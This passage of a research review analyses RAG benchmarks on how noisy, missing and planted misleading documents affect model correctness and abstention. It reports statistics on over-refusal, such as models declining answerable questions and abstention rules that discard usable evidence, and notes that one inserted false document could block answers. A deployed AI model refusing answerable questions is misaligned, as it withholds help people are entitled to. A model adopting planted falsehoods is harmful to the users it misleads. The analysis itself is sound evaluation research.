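Zhang and colleagues also tested four fixed mixes of documents, meant to imitate different sources such as a badly moderated forum or a subject full of misinformation. With plain RAG, correctness and rejection rates were:

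| Gold | Misleading | Other noise | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 75.2 / 2.5 | 63.4 / 16.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 69.9 / 3.6 | 55.4 / 18.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 46.8 / 3.3 | 36.6 / 28.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 47.5 / 4.1 | 33.6 / 32.8 |

The number of misleading documents predicts correctness here much better than the noise ratio does. Llama scored 23 points higher, and Qwen 19 points higher, on the mix with two gold and two misleading documents than on the mix with three of each, although the noise ratio was 80% in the first and 70% in the second. The number of misleading documents also seems to affect how often Qwen abstains. It abstained on 16.6% of questions with one misleading document and 32.8% with four, although every prompt contained at least two gold documents.

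Tests with a single type of noise support this. When none of the noise was misleading, the steep fall began at a noise ratio of about 90% instead of 50%, and irrelevant documents did the least harm. The paper cites a correctness of 40.6% for Llama 3.1 8B with SKR as evidence that misleading documents do serious damage even at 10% noise, but SKR scored 41.5% without any noise, so correctness fell by only about one point.

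False content was also especially harmful in two newer benchmarks. In *RAGStress* (2026), which uses 700 exam questions from 57 subjects and five documents per question, factual corruption and contradictions lowered accuracy by 10 to 71 points, while typos in numbers changed it by at most about 10 points. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a context that could answer the question. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when that document conflicted with the others.

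### What replaces the lost correct answers

As noise rises, a model that would have answered correctly may answer wrongly or abstain. Dividing the increase in a model's rejection rate by its loss in correctness gives a rough idea of which happened more often. With plain RAG, these are the changes between 0% and 100% noise:

| | Correctness lost (points) | Increase in rejection rate (points) | Increase ÷ loss |
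|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 3.5 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.0 | 10.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.3 | 21.9 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3 | 31.4 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.1 | 36.0 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.3 | 40.8 | 61% |

As noise increased, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost the same amount of correctness, but R1 replaced far more of its lost correct answers with abstentions. The amount of correctness a model loses therefore doesn't determine its rejection rate, which can even fall as correctness does. Between 0% and 50% noise, Llama 3.1 70B lost 6.9 points of correctness while its rejection rate fell from 6.8% to 5.4%.

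The larger models in the table fit Zhang and colleagues' description of Llama as "aggressive" and Qwen as "conservative", but the smallest models show the reverse. With ten gold documents, Llama 3.2 1B abstained on 34.1% of questions and Qwen2.5 1.5B on 0.6%. Abstention also depends on the prompt. With 100% noise, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 45.2% of questions with the plain prompt and 17.9% with Chain-of-Note.

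Some of Qwen2.5 7B's abstentions were unnecessary. With ten gold documents, it abstained on 13.8% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 2.4%, but both models gave wrong or incomplete answers to 13.5%. Qwen's correctness was therefore about 11 points lower. Qwen's rejection rate rose to 30.7% at 70% noise, when the prompt still contained three gold documents. DeepSeek-V3's abstentions were better timed. It abstained on 8.4% of questions at 70% noise, 12.8% at 90%, and 30.8% when no gold documents remained.

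Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 65.6% of questions when it had no documents and on 45% when it had ten useless ones, so it is doubtful that its 45% rejection rate shows it recognised much of the noise. The useless documents made it answer more often and less correctly. Llama 3.1 8B reacted in the same way, with its rejection rate falling from 14.8% to 5.9%. For the larger versions, pure noise raised the rejection rate, from 7.2% to 16.8% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 34.7% to 45.3% for Qwen2.5 72B. These two may well have detected a problem with some of the documents.

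### A ranking that depends on the penalty

With plain RAG and 100% noise, Llama 3.1 8B has more than twice the correctness of Qwen2.5 7B. To score the two models with a wrong-answer penalty, one can treat everything that is neither correct nor an abstention as wrong:

| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong (approximate) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0 | 5.9 | 76.1 | 18.0 | −58.1 |
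| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 7.4 | −40.0 |

The ranking reverses at a λ of about 0.37. The wrong-answer share is approximate because correctness includes partial credit. An answer graded 3 out of 5 adds 0.6 to the "correct" column and 0.4 to the "wrong" column, so the "wrong" column measures lost credit, not the number of wrong answers.

Qwen scores higher than Llama at λ = 1 because it answers less often, even though its answers are less accurate. Dividing correctness by the share of questions answered gives about 19% for Llama and 14% for Qwen. Refusing every question would score 0, which is better than both models for any λ above 0.24. Qwen is not the best of these three options at any penalty.

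Qwen's tendency to abstain also lowers its score when the documents are good. With ten gold documents and λ = 1, Qwen scores 59.2 and Llama scores 70.6. If some questions came with ten gold documents and the rest with ten noise documents, Qwen would have the higher average score only when more than 39% of questions got noise.

### Why SKR and DRAGIN decline slowly

As noise rises from 0% to 100%, correctness with Llama 3.1 8B falls by 66 points for plain RAG, 26 for DRAGIN and less than five for SKR. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SKR and DRAGIN assess how useful the documents are, which filters out noise but may also block useful context.

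SKR does lose useful context. With ten gold documents available, it scored 41.5%, while plain RAG scored 84.1%. But the version in this benchmark asks the model directly whether it needs more information, without showing it any documents, so its decision is the same whether the documents are gold or noise. According to the benchmark paper's appendix, every method used the best settings from its original paper, but the direct question was not the best version of SKR in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

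The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often SKR used documents. Suppose the model asks for documents on a share $s$ of questions, and that these are no easier or harder than the rest. At noise ratio $x$,

$$\text{SKR}(x)\approx s\cdot\text{plain}(x)+(1-s)\cdot\text{closed-book}$$

Only the first term changes with noise, so $s$ is SKR's fall in correctness divided by plain RAG's. This share is about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B (4.8/66.1), about 13% for Qwen2.5 7B and 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. With these shares, the formula reproduces the scores of all three models at 0% and 100% noise to within about two points. The shares are approximate because the questions that trigger retrieval are probably harder than average, but SKR evidently answered most questions without retrieval.

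This explains why its scores on pure noise are so close to the closed-book scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.7% on pure noise and 36.8% closed-book, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 17.1% and 16.3%. Llama 3.1 70B requested documents more often and scored lower on pure noise (49.4%) than closed-book (54.8%).

The same calculation for DRAGIN with Llama 3.1 8B gives a share of 39% and comes within two points of its scores at 0%, 50%, 90% and 100% noise. Because DRAGIN searches only when the model seems uncertain, it too can miss good documents without evaluating them. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share is about 9%, and correctness with ten gold documents is 20.3%, compared with 72.7% for plain RAG.

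Zhang and colleagues also compared each answer with the model's closed-book answer to the same question, which shows what relying on memory saved and what it cost. For Llama 3.1 8B, in points of correctness:

| | Plain RAG: gained / lost | SKR: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% noise | 49.9 / 2.6 | 9.7 / 4.9 |
| 100% noise | 5.5 / 24.2 | 5.8 / 5.9 |

SKR avoided about 18 points of losses when every document was noise, but gave up about 40 points of gains when every document was gold. (Its small gains and losses on pure noise may largely be random differences between two attempts to answer from memory.)

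### Do other methods beat plain RAG on pure noise?

Zhang and colleagues' full results don't support their claim that every method except Chain-of-Note beats plain RAG by a significant margin when all the documents are noise. SKR beat plain RAG with all ten models, and DRAGIN did so with four of the five it was paired with. But Corrective RAG, which grades documents and discards those that look irrelevant, beat plain RAG with only three of eight models. It scored lower than plain RAG with Qwen2.5 72B (13.6% against 14.2%) and with both R1 distillations, which are Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (22.0% against 22.7% for the 8B version, and 25.9% against 28.0% for the 70B one). Several of these gaps are too small to mean much.

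Chain-of-Note beat plain RAG with seven of the ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it scored 27.5% compared with 17.9%. It did worse than plain RAG with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so the claim that it is an exception may be based mainly on those two models.

Closed-book answering is a more demanding comparison, because a method that recognised pure noise could ignore it and answer from the model's own knowledge. For the six models with published closed-book scores, no method beat those scores by more than a point.

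When every document was gold, Corrective RAG lowered the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.1% to 70.9%, so the method must have lost or damaged good evidence. With three gold and three misleading documents, it raised Llama's correctness from 46.8% to 54.8%, more than any other method did. With two gold and four misleading documents, it slightly lowered Llama's correctness but raised that of Qwen2.5 7B by nine points. The method can evidently help against misleading documents, even though its evaluator scores relevance, not accuracy. The benchmark used one pair of thresholds throughout, whereas Yan and colleagues chose thresholds for each task, so better settings might change these results.

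### When it pays to rely on memory

SKR loses a lot on clean contexts and gains on wholly noisy ones, so its value depends on how common each is. Suppose a share $w$ of questions comes with ten noise documents and the rest with ten gold ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, SKR scores 42.6 points below plain RAG on the clean contexts and 18.7 points above it on the noisy ones. SKR has the higher average when

$$18.7\,w>42.6\,(1-w),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>\frac{42.6}{42.6+18.7}\approx 0.70$$

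Retrieval would have to fail completely for about 70% of questions to reach the break-even point. For Llama 3.1 70B, the differences are 19.2 and 20.5 points, and the break-even share is about 48%. The larger model can answer more questions correctly without documents, so it loses less by ignoring good ones. Qwen2.5 7B can answer few questions correctly without documents, or at least seldom does, and its break-even share is 83%.

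Penalising wrong answers changes these shares, but not always in SKR's favour. With λ = 1 and the same approximation for wrong answers, the share falls to about 63% for Llama 3.1 8B but rises to 56% for Llama 3.1 70B. On pure noise, plain RAG with the 70B model avoids some penalties by abstaining on 16.8% of questions, while SKR abstains on only 7.3%.

These break-even shares all assume that the bad contexts contain no gold document. If each contained one gold document and nine noise documents, SKR would do worse than plain RAG with all three models, on good and bad contexts alike. Of the ten models in the benchmark, only DeepSeek-R1 did better with SKR than with plain RAG at 90% noise (60.4% against 57.9%). A builder deciding whether to use this kind of method should therefore measure how often retrieval finds nothing useful, rather than the average noise ratio, which could be 80% even if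 every retrieval found something useful.

### Abstaining when no document has the answer

Chen and colleagues tested the extreme case two years earlier with RGB, their benchmark built from news stories. In its negative rejection test, all five documents are on topic but none contains the answer. They prompt the model to reply with a fixed sentence about insufficient information. Unlike pure noise in Magic Mushroom, the test doesn't deliberately add false documents.

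The six models, all from 2022 and 2023, mostly answered anyway. When ChatGPT judged which responses amounted to refusals, the highest rejection rates were 45.0% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, both for ChatGPT's own responses. Counting only the exact refusal sentence gave much lower rates. ChatGPT's rate in Chinese fell to 5.3%, so a program that searched for that sentence would have missed most of its refusals in Chinese.

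Two of the wrong answers show how related text misled a model. Asked who will direct the film *Irredeemable*, ChatGLM2-6B named Adam McKay because a document said that the "writer-director" was attached to the project. Asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, it gave Germany's results from 2018.

A model that answers well despite noise doesn't seem to be able to abstain as well. With one gold document and four noise documents, ChatGPT answered 76.0% of the English questions correctly. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) reran RGB with GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o-mini. With the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy did not fall as the noise ratio rose to 80%. But when every document was noise, its rejection rate stayed below 50% in all five set-ups they tried.

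Four of these set-ups used GraphRAG, software that turns documents into a knowledge graph, a network of people, things and the relations between them. GPT-4o-mini abstained on 42.7% of questions and GPT-3.5 on 33% when the prompt told the model to use only the documents and to reject the question if the documents were insufficient. With GraphRAG's default prompt and the same documents, GPT-4o-mini abstained on 12.7%, so the change in instructions made a difference of 30 percentage points.

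Chen and colleagues chose recent news so that models couldn't answer from memory. But the rerun used GPT-4o-mini, which came out in 2024, after the news in question, and probably learned some of it in training. Some of its failures to abstain may therefore be correct answers, which the rejection rate doesn't distinguish from wrong ones.

### Newer models with gaps in their documents

The models in Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, are mostly from 2025. The benchmark starts from 491 real queries to Chinese business systems, in fields including medicine, law, finance and energy, and adds instructions about format, tone and the use of evidence. In 227 cases, the documents are related to the query but don't contain enough to answer it. The share of these cases in which a model refused varied widely:

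| | Refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning version) | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3 30B (standard version) | 6.6% |

The best result is close to ChatGPT's from 2023, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to show whether models have improved. An RGB prompt asks one short question and gives the exact words for a refusal. An EnterpriseRAG query comes with eight instructions on average, and a model may concentrate on producing the requested report. Instructions about missing or conflicting evidence were associated with significantly more refusals in only two of 13 cases, though Miao and colleagues did not assign these instructions at random, so the queries that had them may have differed in other ways.

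Miao and colleagues equate Qwen3 30B's 6.6% refusal rate with hallucination in the other 93.4% of cases. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because the judge was told to count any attempt to answer from parametric knowledge as a failed refusal, even a correct one. Only 12 of the 227 gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers created the others. On a sample of 50 cases, the judge agreed with human experts 87% of the time.

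Neither this test nor RGB's negative rejection test includes questions that the model should answer. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. Thakur and colleagues avoid this in DeclineCraft, their October 2026 benchmark, by mixing 300 unanswerable questions, about Minecraft features too recent for the documents, with 700 answerable ones. With five retrieved passages, these were some of the results for 27 models (the Gemini, Gemma and Qwen3.5 results are with reasoning turned off):

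| | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most reliably on unanswerable questions but also declined a fifth of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B abstained almost as reliably and declined only 4.3% of the answerable questions. (Gemma also helped check the questions and grade the answers, but the researchers found that it favoured its own model family by only about one point.) A model can therefore reject unanswerable questions at a high rate without refusing many answerable ones. Correct abstention had no significant association with a model's size or release date.

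Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on abstention. In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B refused 18 percentage points more often than the standard version. In DeclineCraft, turning reasoning on raised correct abstentions from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B but lowered them from 83.3% to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

In DeclineCraft, retrieval made models more likely to abstain. Averaged over all models and reasoning settings, they correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without documents and 56.4% with five passages. The small models in Magic Mushroom abstained less often when they received pure noise. The type of document may explain the difference, because passages that describe every kind of horse armor except the one in the question show that the answer is missing, while a misleading document supplies a false one.

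Thakur and colleagues lost part of the improvement when they let models request up to two more rounds of passages. Correct abstentions fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature the documents didn't cover, but after another search it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

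## Missing evidence and misleading evidence

GPT-OSS 120B could have caught its mistake about the Sulfur Cube by reading more carefully, because a reader can notice that evidence is missing from a text. Careful reading doesn't help with the Murakami article, where a fluent falsehood appears in place of the missing evidence.

### Why a check for enough information passes a falsehood

Most instructions to abstain tell the model to check whether the documents contain enough information. This is close to the definition of sufficient context from Joren and colleagues, which requires only that the text support some plausible answer. Let $S(Q,C)$ be 1 if context $C$ passes this check for question $Q$. If someone replaces the true answer $A$ with another name $B$ of the same kind wherever it appears, then

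$$S(Q,C)=1\;\Rightarrow\;S(Q,C_{A\to B})=1$$

The edited text supports $B$ as well as the original supported $A$. Neither the question nor the edited text gives a system reason to doubt $B$, so a reason to reject the text has to come from another document, the model's parametric knowledge, or the system's information about the source.

Setiawan gives the example of a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The retrieved passage describes Tami Lynn, born in New Orleans in 1942. The passage reads just as smoothly and is just as relevant when "Anne Archer" replaces her name.

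### One question, four contexts

GRAB-RAG, the benchmark that Setiawan released in August 2026, puts the same questions to a model with different evidence, so any change in how often it abstains must come from the passages. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. Each context has five passages:

- Supportive: all five are gold passages, with repeats, since most questions have only one or two.
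- Degraded: three are gold and two are "hard negatives", which the retriever ranked highly but which don't contain the answer.
- Missing: all five are hard negatives.
- Misleading: one is a gold passage edited to support a wrong answer, and four are hard negatives.

A program made the edits by replacing names with others of the same type, shifting years by 10 to 30, and changing other numbers by 10% to 30%. It found an acceptable edit for 202 of the Natural Questions and 330 of the HotpotQA questions. Setiawan read 200 of the edits and judged 13% of them broken, such as one that said Indonesia fought the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. The models did slightly worse when the broken edits were excluded, so those edits don't explain the results.

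The models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all in compressed versions that run on a home graphics card. Each used five abstention policies:

1. With no cue, the prompt tells the model to answer using only the context and doesn't tell it when to abstain.
2. The explicit rule adds that the model should abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information.
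3. The reasoned rule tells the model to analyse step by step whether the context is sufficient, and then decide.
4. The memory comparison applies the explicit rule and also asks the question closed-book. If both attempts produce answers that differ, the system abstains.
5. The contradiction check also asks the question closed-book, but then has an NLI model compare each passage with the closed-book answer. If any passage contradicts that answer, the system abstains.

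The last two policies keep the answer from the documents if the closed-book attempt produces no answer or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100. The averages over three models and two datasets were:

| Policy | Answered with misleading evidence | Abstained on answerable questions, supportive context | Answered with supportive context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Explicit rule | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) | 79.3% |
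| Reasoned rule | 37.8% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Memory comparison | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

"Answerable" here means that the model answered correctly from the supportive context under the explicit rule, so the explicit rule's own figure in the second column must be zero. However, the rule turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

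The explicit rule worked almost perfectly when evidence was missing, with no model answering more than 1% of the questions on either dataset. When evidence was misleading, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name or number.

### What the 41.6% measures

The average combines very different results across the datasets. Under the explicit rule, the models answered 63% of the Natural Questions items with misleading context but only 20% of the HotpotQA ones. Setiawan suggests that an edit often breaks the chain of facts in a multi-hop question, so the model notices an inconsistency. Missing evidence may also be a simpler reason, since HotpotQA questions have two gold passages and the misleading context includes only an edited version of one. In many of these cases, a model could therefore abstain because evidence is missing, without noticing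 the false information. The 63% is probably the better estimate of how often models answer when a falsehood is the only problem with the context.

Even on Natural Questions, it is hard to say how many abstentions occur because the models reject the edited passage. The supportive contexts repeat the evidence five times, while the misleading ones contain the edited passage once among four hard negatives. A context with one true passage among four hard negatives would show how often the models abstain because they overlook the relevant passage, but GRAB-RAG does not include one.

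The prompts also matter, since a model told to use only the context is following instructions when it answers "Anne Archer". The experiment shows that telling a model to check for enough information doesn't protect against false information, but these models might still notice the falsehood if a prompt asked them to look for one.

Setiawan limits the conclusions to small models with no extra training and to short English answers. The program's edits may be more regular than the falsehoods that a retriever finds in practice. The questions that allowed a clean edit were easier than the rest, with accuracy 23 points higher on Natural Questions. GRAB-RAG also doesn't cover cases where several sources disagree.

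### Why step-by-step reasoning helped so little

The reasoned rule lowered the answer rate with misleading evidence by less than four points. Most of that drop came from Phi, whose rate fell from 43.1% to 25.7% on Natural Questions. But Phi also began abstaining on 16.2% of the answerable questions with supportive context, so it was abstaining more in general. Llama's rate didn't change on Natural Questions and rose by three points on HotpotQA.

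Setiawan's explanation is that the model was told to consider whether the context was sufficient, not whether it was true. A model that thoroughly analyzes a fluent but false passage will correctly judge it sufficient.

The output format is a second possible explanation. To prevent formatting errors, Setiawan forced every response into four fields in a fixed order: decision, answer, confidence and reasoning. The model therefore chose whether to answer or abstain before it wrote any reasoning. The wording of the reasoned rule may have changed the decision, but the written analysis came too late to affect it, so GRAB-RAG is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

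Better evidence comes from Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*. They used language models to introduce flaws into questions and passages, including contradictions, ambiguities, false premises and missing information. A model had to refuse and also name the right type of flaw. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Missing information was the easiest flaw for the more than 30 models they tested. It was also the label that models tended to give when the real flaw was something else, which fits the idea that models treat abstention mainly as a response to gaps. (These flaws are all detectable from the question and passages, so even this benchmark leaves out the lone falsehood.)

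### Checking the documents against the model's memory

The memory comparison, which uses information from outside the documents, cut the answer rate with misleading evidence from 41.6% to 13.3%. However, that information is unreliable, since the models' closed-book accuracy was only 12%.

Suppose the model's closed-book answer to the song question is "Dusty Springfield", which is wrong. If the passage names Anne Archer, who is also wrong, the two answers differ and the system rightly abstains. If the passage correctly names Tami Lynn, the answers also differ, so the system abstains and loses a correct answer. The confidence cutoff of 50 was meant to exclude unreliable guesses, but the models reported an average confidence of 91.4 when answering closed-book, so it excluded almost none.

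This accounts for the 49.8% in the table. Under the explicit rule, the models answered roughly 46% of all questions correctly from supportive contexts, as measured by exact match, so abstaining on half of these loses about one correct answer for every four questions asked. Answers counted as agreeing if their word overlap (F1) was at least 0.8, but any threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 gave nearly the same results because most disagreements were complete.

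Phi declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions closed-book, so there was rarely an answer from memory to use in the comparison. Its answer rate with misleading evidence fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The contradiction check kept more of the correct answers because it abstains only when a passage conflicts with the closed-book answer. It can still accept a false claim that matches a wrong closed-book answer. To see how many unnecessary abstentions came from wrong closed-book answers, Setiawan reran the check for Llama on Natural Questions, using the true answer instead of the closed-book one. Unnecessary abstentions fell from 30.5% to 1.1% with supportive context, but only from 63.9% to 58.3% with degraded context.

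The 58.3% is a problem for the method, because the degraded context is more realistic than the misleading one and the check was now given the true answer. Setiawan suggests that the NLI model mistakes some passages that merely lack the answer for contradictions. If two such passages set off the check more than half the time, the four in a misleading context would probably set it off more often. Some of the apparent success against falsehoods may therefore come from false alarms about the other passages.

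Comparing a model's closed-book answers with retrieved documents should be more useful when more of those answers are correct. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly closed-book, so a disagreement between its answer and a document would be a much better warning than it was for the models in GRAB-RAG. By default, though, GPT-4o often followed the document. With three false passages in the prompt, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 57% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book, and Llama did so for 56%.

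The false passages caused only part of this loss. With three supposedly correct Wikipedia passages, the models still lost 38% and 42% of their correct answers. A search program had picked those passages, and some may have been incomplete or irrelevant. False passages added another 19 percentage points of losses for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. Neither model had the option to abstain.

### When missing evidence is hard to notice

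GRAB-RAG makes missing evidence look like a solved problem, but a legal study from September 2026 found that it depends on what the retriever returns instead. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They removed the gold passage and everything from the same part of the source book, then gave the models ten other passages. Four open-weight models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered each question, for 400 responses per row:

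| How the ten passages were chosen | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe (averaged word vectors) | 90.0% |
| Contriever (learned vectors) | 76.8% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 74.0% |
| Nomic (learned vectors) | 73.8% |

The models failed to refuse 5% of the time with random passages and about 25% of the time with the three methods that find closely related ones. Someone who doesn't know that a more specific legal rule exists can mistake a passage about a related rule for an answer. Legal questions also leave more room for inference than the short factual ones in GRAB-RAG, which may be why the failure rates are much higher here.

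Kochergin and Konovalov found that contexts without the gold document can still contain the answer, so some of these failures may have been legitimate answers. Franzone and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the surrounding topic, but a law book can state the same rule in two distant chapters.

Related passages also made the models refuse more when they should have answered. With the gold passage and nine random ones, the models attempted 78.5% of the questions. With the gold passage and nine chosen by any of the other methods, they attempted between 70.2% and 75.0%. The passages chosen by GloVe lowered the rate most, although the models had rejected them fairly easily when the gold passage was missing. How confusing a passage is evidently depends on what else is in the prompt.

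### A small classifier for misleading documents

If missing and misleading evidence are different problems, a system could use a different component for each. *Sieve and Sage*, also from September 2026, does this with three retrieval states:

| State | Documents in the set | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | At least one gold document, no misleading ones | Answer |
| Unanswerable | Only documents without the answer | Abstain for lack of evidence |
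| Distracted | At least one gold document and at least one misleading one | Abstain because of the misleading evidence |

The Sieve is a classifier with 149 million parameters that reads the question and all five documents together. If it puts the probability that the document set is distracted at 0.5 or higher, the system abstains immediately. Otherwise, the set goes to the Sage, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, which either answers or replies that the evidence is missing. The Sieve needs about a fourteenth of the computation, so rejecting a set early saves time. The whole system was up to twice as fast as an earlier model trained to abstain.

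The three states leave out a set with a misleading document and no gold one, which is the case GRAB-RAG tests. The researchers trained the Sieve to separate answerable sets from ones with a conflicting document. If the Murakami article is the only document that names a winner, there is no conflict to find, so the Sieve would probably let the set through and the Sage would find an answer in it. The Sieve paper doesn't test this prediction.

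Some of the misleading documents in the tests replace the answer with another, some deny it, and some, called adversarial, describe a different subject. The table compares the full system with a language model fine-tuned to do the whole task itself. Accuracy counts correct answers to answerable sets and appropriate abstentions on the others. The detection score is the full system's F1, from 0 to 1, for recognising distracted sets.

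| Dataset | Accuracy, language model alone | Accuracy, full system | Detection score | Answerable sets wrongly rejected by full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-google | 66.4% | 79.6% | 0.94 | 7 of 51 |
| RealtimeQA | 53.5% | 80.2% | 0.90 | 11 of 34 |
| MedQA | 48.9% | 68.2% | 0.96 | 16 of 116 |
| AstroQA | 55.0% | 63.0% | 0.93 | 69 of 99 |
| BioASQ | 42.8% | 42.8% | 0.77 | 11 of 75 |
| NQ-wiki | 79.2% | 63.8% | 0.74 | 169 of 889 |
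| WebQ | 74.6% | 57.8% | 0.73 | 132 of 545 |
| RAG-Bench | 39.7% | 36.8% | 0.34 | 207 of 912 |

The full system did better on four datasets and worse on three. It wrongly rejected between 14% and 70% of the answerable sets, depending on the dataset. The 70% rate on AstroQA, a dataset of astronomy questions, probably came mostly from the language model, since the Sieve flagged only 3.7% of the conflict-free sets there.

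The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because between 66% and 88% of the sets in each dataset call for abstention. If any abstention counts as appropriate when the system shouldn't have answered, the full system responded appropriately to 335 of the 491 MedQA sets, while refusing every question would have been appropriate for 375. By this count, blanket refusal beats the full system on seven of the eight datasets, though by only one set on AstroQA. The exception is NQ-google, where the full system gets 178 of 226 sets right and blanket refusal gets 175. The language model alone gets 186 on NQ-google, so the full system's higher accuracy in the table seems to come from giving the right reason for abstaining.

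It is also unclear what the Sieve learned to detect. *Sieve and Sage* argues that it recognises inconsistencies between documents, because it was trained only on replaced answers yet also catches the other two kinds of misleading document. But the adversarial documents don't contradict the gold ones. In one example, the question is where Iowa State's football coach came from, and the adversarial text gives the home town of a player at Minnesota State. A detector of contradictions shouldn't be able to find such documents, yet versions of the Sieve adapted to astronomy or biomedical abstracts scored at least 95 out of 100 at detecting them among medical documents.

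The Sieve may partly be recognising machine-written text. A language model wrote the false documents in its training data, while the true ones came from a search engine. The full system did worse than the language model alone on three datasets, which also had the lowest detection scores and took their conflicting documents from earlier studies. The datasets differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. If the Sieve does rely on signs of machine writing, operators would have reason to worry, because people also write many misleading documents, which it could miss.

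### Should a system reject mixed evidence?

The Ernaux report and the Murakami article together make a distracted set, so *Sieve and Sage* would have the system abstain and would score the answer "Annie Ernaux" as an error. The argument for the rule is that conflicting documents are a warning sign, and that in fields like medicine a plausible mistake can do more harm than no answer. A small model without reliable knowledge of its own may also have no good way to choose between two confidently written documents.

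But the gold evidence is still there, and models can often use it. When the researchers changed one document in an answerable NQ-wiki set to conflict with the others, an untrained language model's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 24.5%, about three-quarters of its original level. When the changed document instead denied the true answer, accuracy rose to 54.7%, probably because the denial repeated the right name. Abstaining on all these sets would lose those correct answers. Abstaining may still be better for a model that is wrong most of the time, but at 32.4% accuracy, a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 1 would favour abstaining on the unaltered sets as well.

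The rule is hardest to defend for the adversarial documents. A text about a Minnesota State player neither contains nor contradicts the answer, much like the Gurnah report, and an answerable set can, by definition, include documents without the answer.

Mixed evidence is also common. Setiawan cites an estimate by Siyi Liu and colleagues (2025) that roughly 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Retrieving more documents makes conflict more likely. If each document independently has a 5% chance of being misleading, a set of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one misleading document, and a set of 20 has a 64% chance. Under a strict rule, the model would refuse more often as the search became more thorough, and anyone able to add one false document to the collection could block an answer.

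To recover some of the rejected sets, the researchers removed each of the five documents in turn, had the Sieve check the remaining four, and passed a clean set to the Sage. Accuracy was 86.7% on 113 rejected sets from NQ-google and 94.3% on 71 from RealtimeQA. Much of what the rule discards therefore seems usable.

These results are better than the procedure should produce if a set has only one gold document. Removing the Murakami article resolves the conflict over the prize, but so does removing the Ernaux report, and then the Sage would answer "Haruki Murakami". The procedure can work if several documents support the true answer, because then the conflict ends only when the false document is removed. It can also work if the Sieve recognises false documents by their style.

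Another approach is to train the model to answer despite conflict and abstain only when nothing supports an answer. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trains one model on three versions of each question: one with supporting evidence, one with conflicting evidence and one with no relevant evidence. In tests on four datasets with three model families, the trained models abstained when retrieval had missed the evidence. On questions with supporting evidence, their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of models trained on conflicting evidence but never taught to abstain. So far, the method has worked only when evidence is missing altogether, and judging whether partial evidence is enough remains an open problem.

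## Refusing questions the model could have answered

Abstaining when no document supports an answer is a mistake if the model could have answered correctly without the documents. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the questions models refuse when given documents with those they can answer without them.

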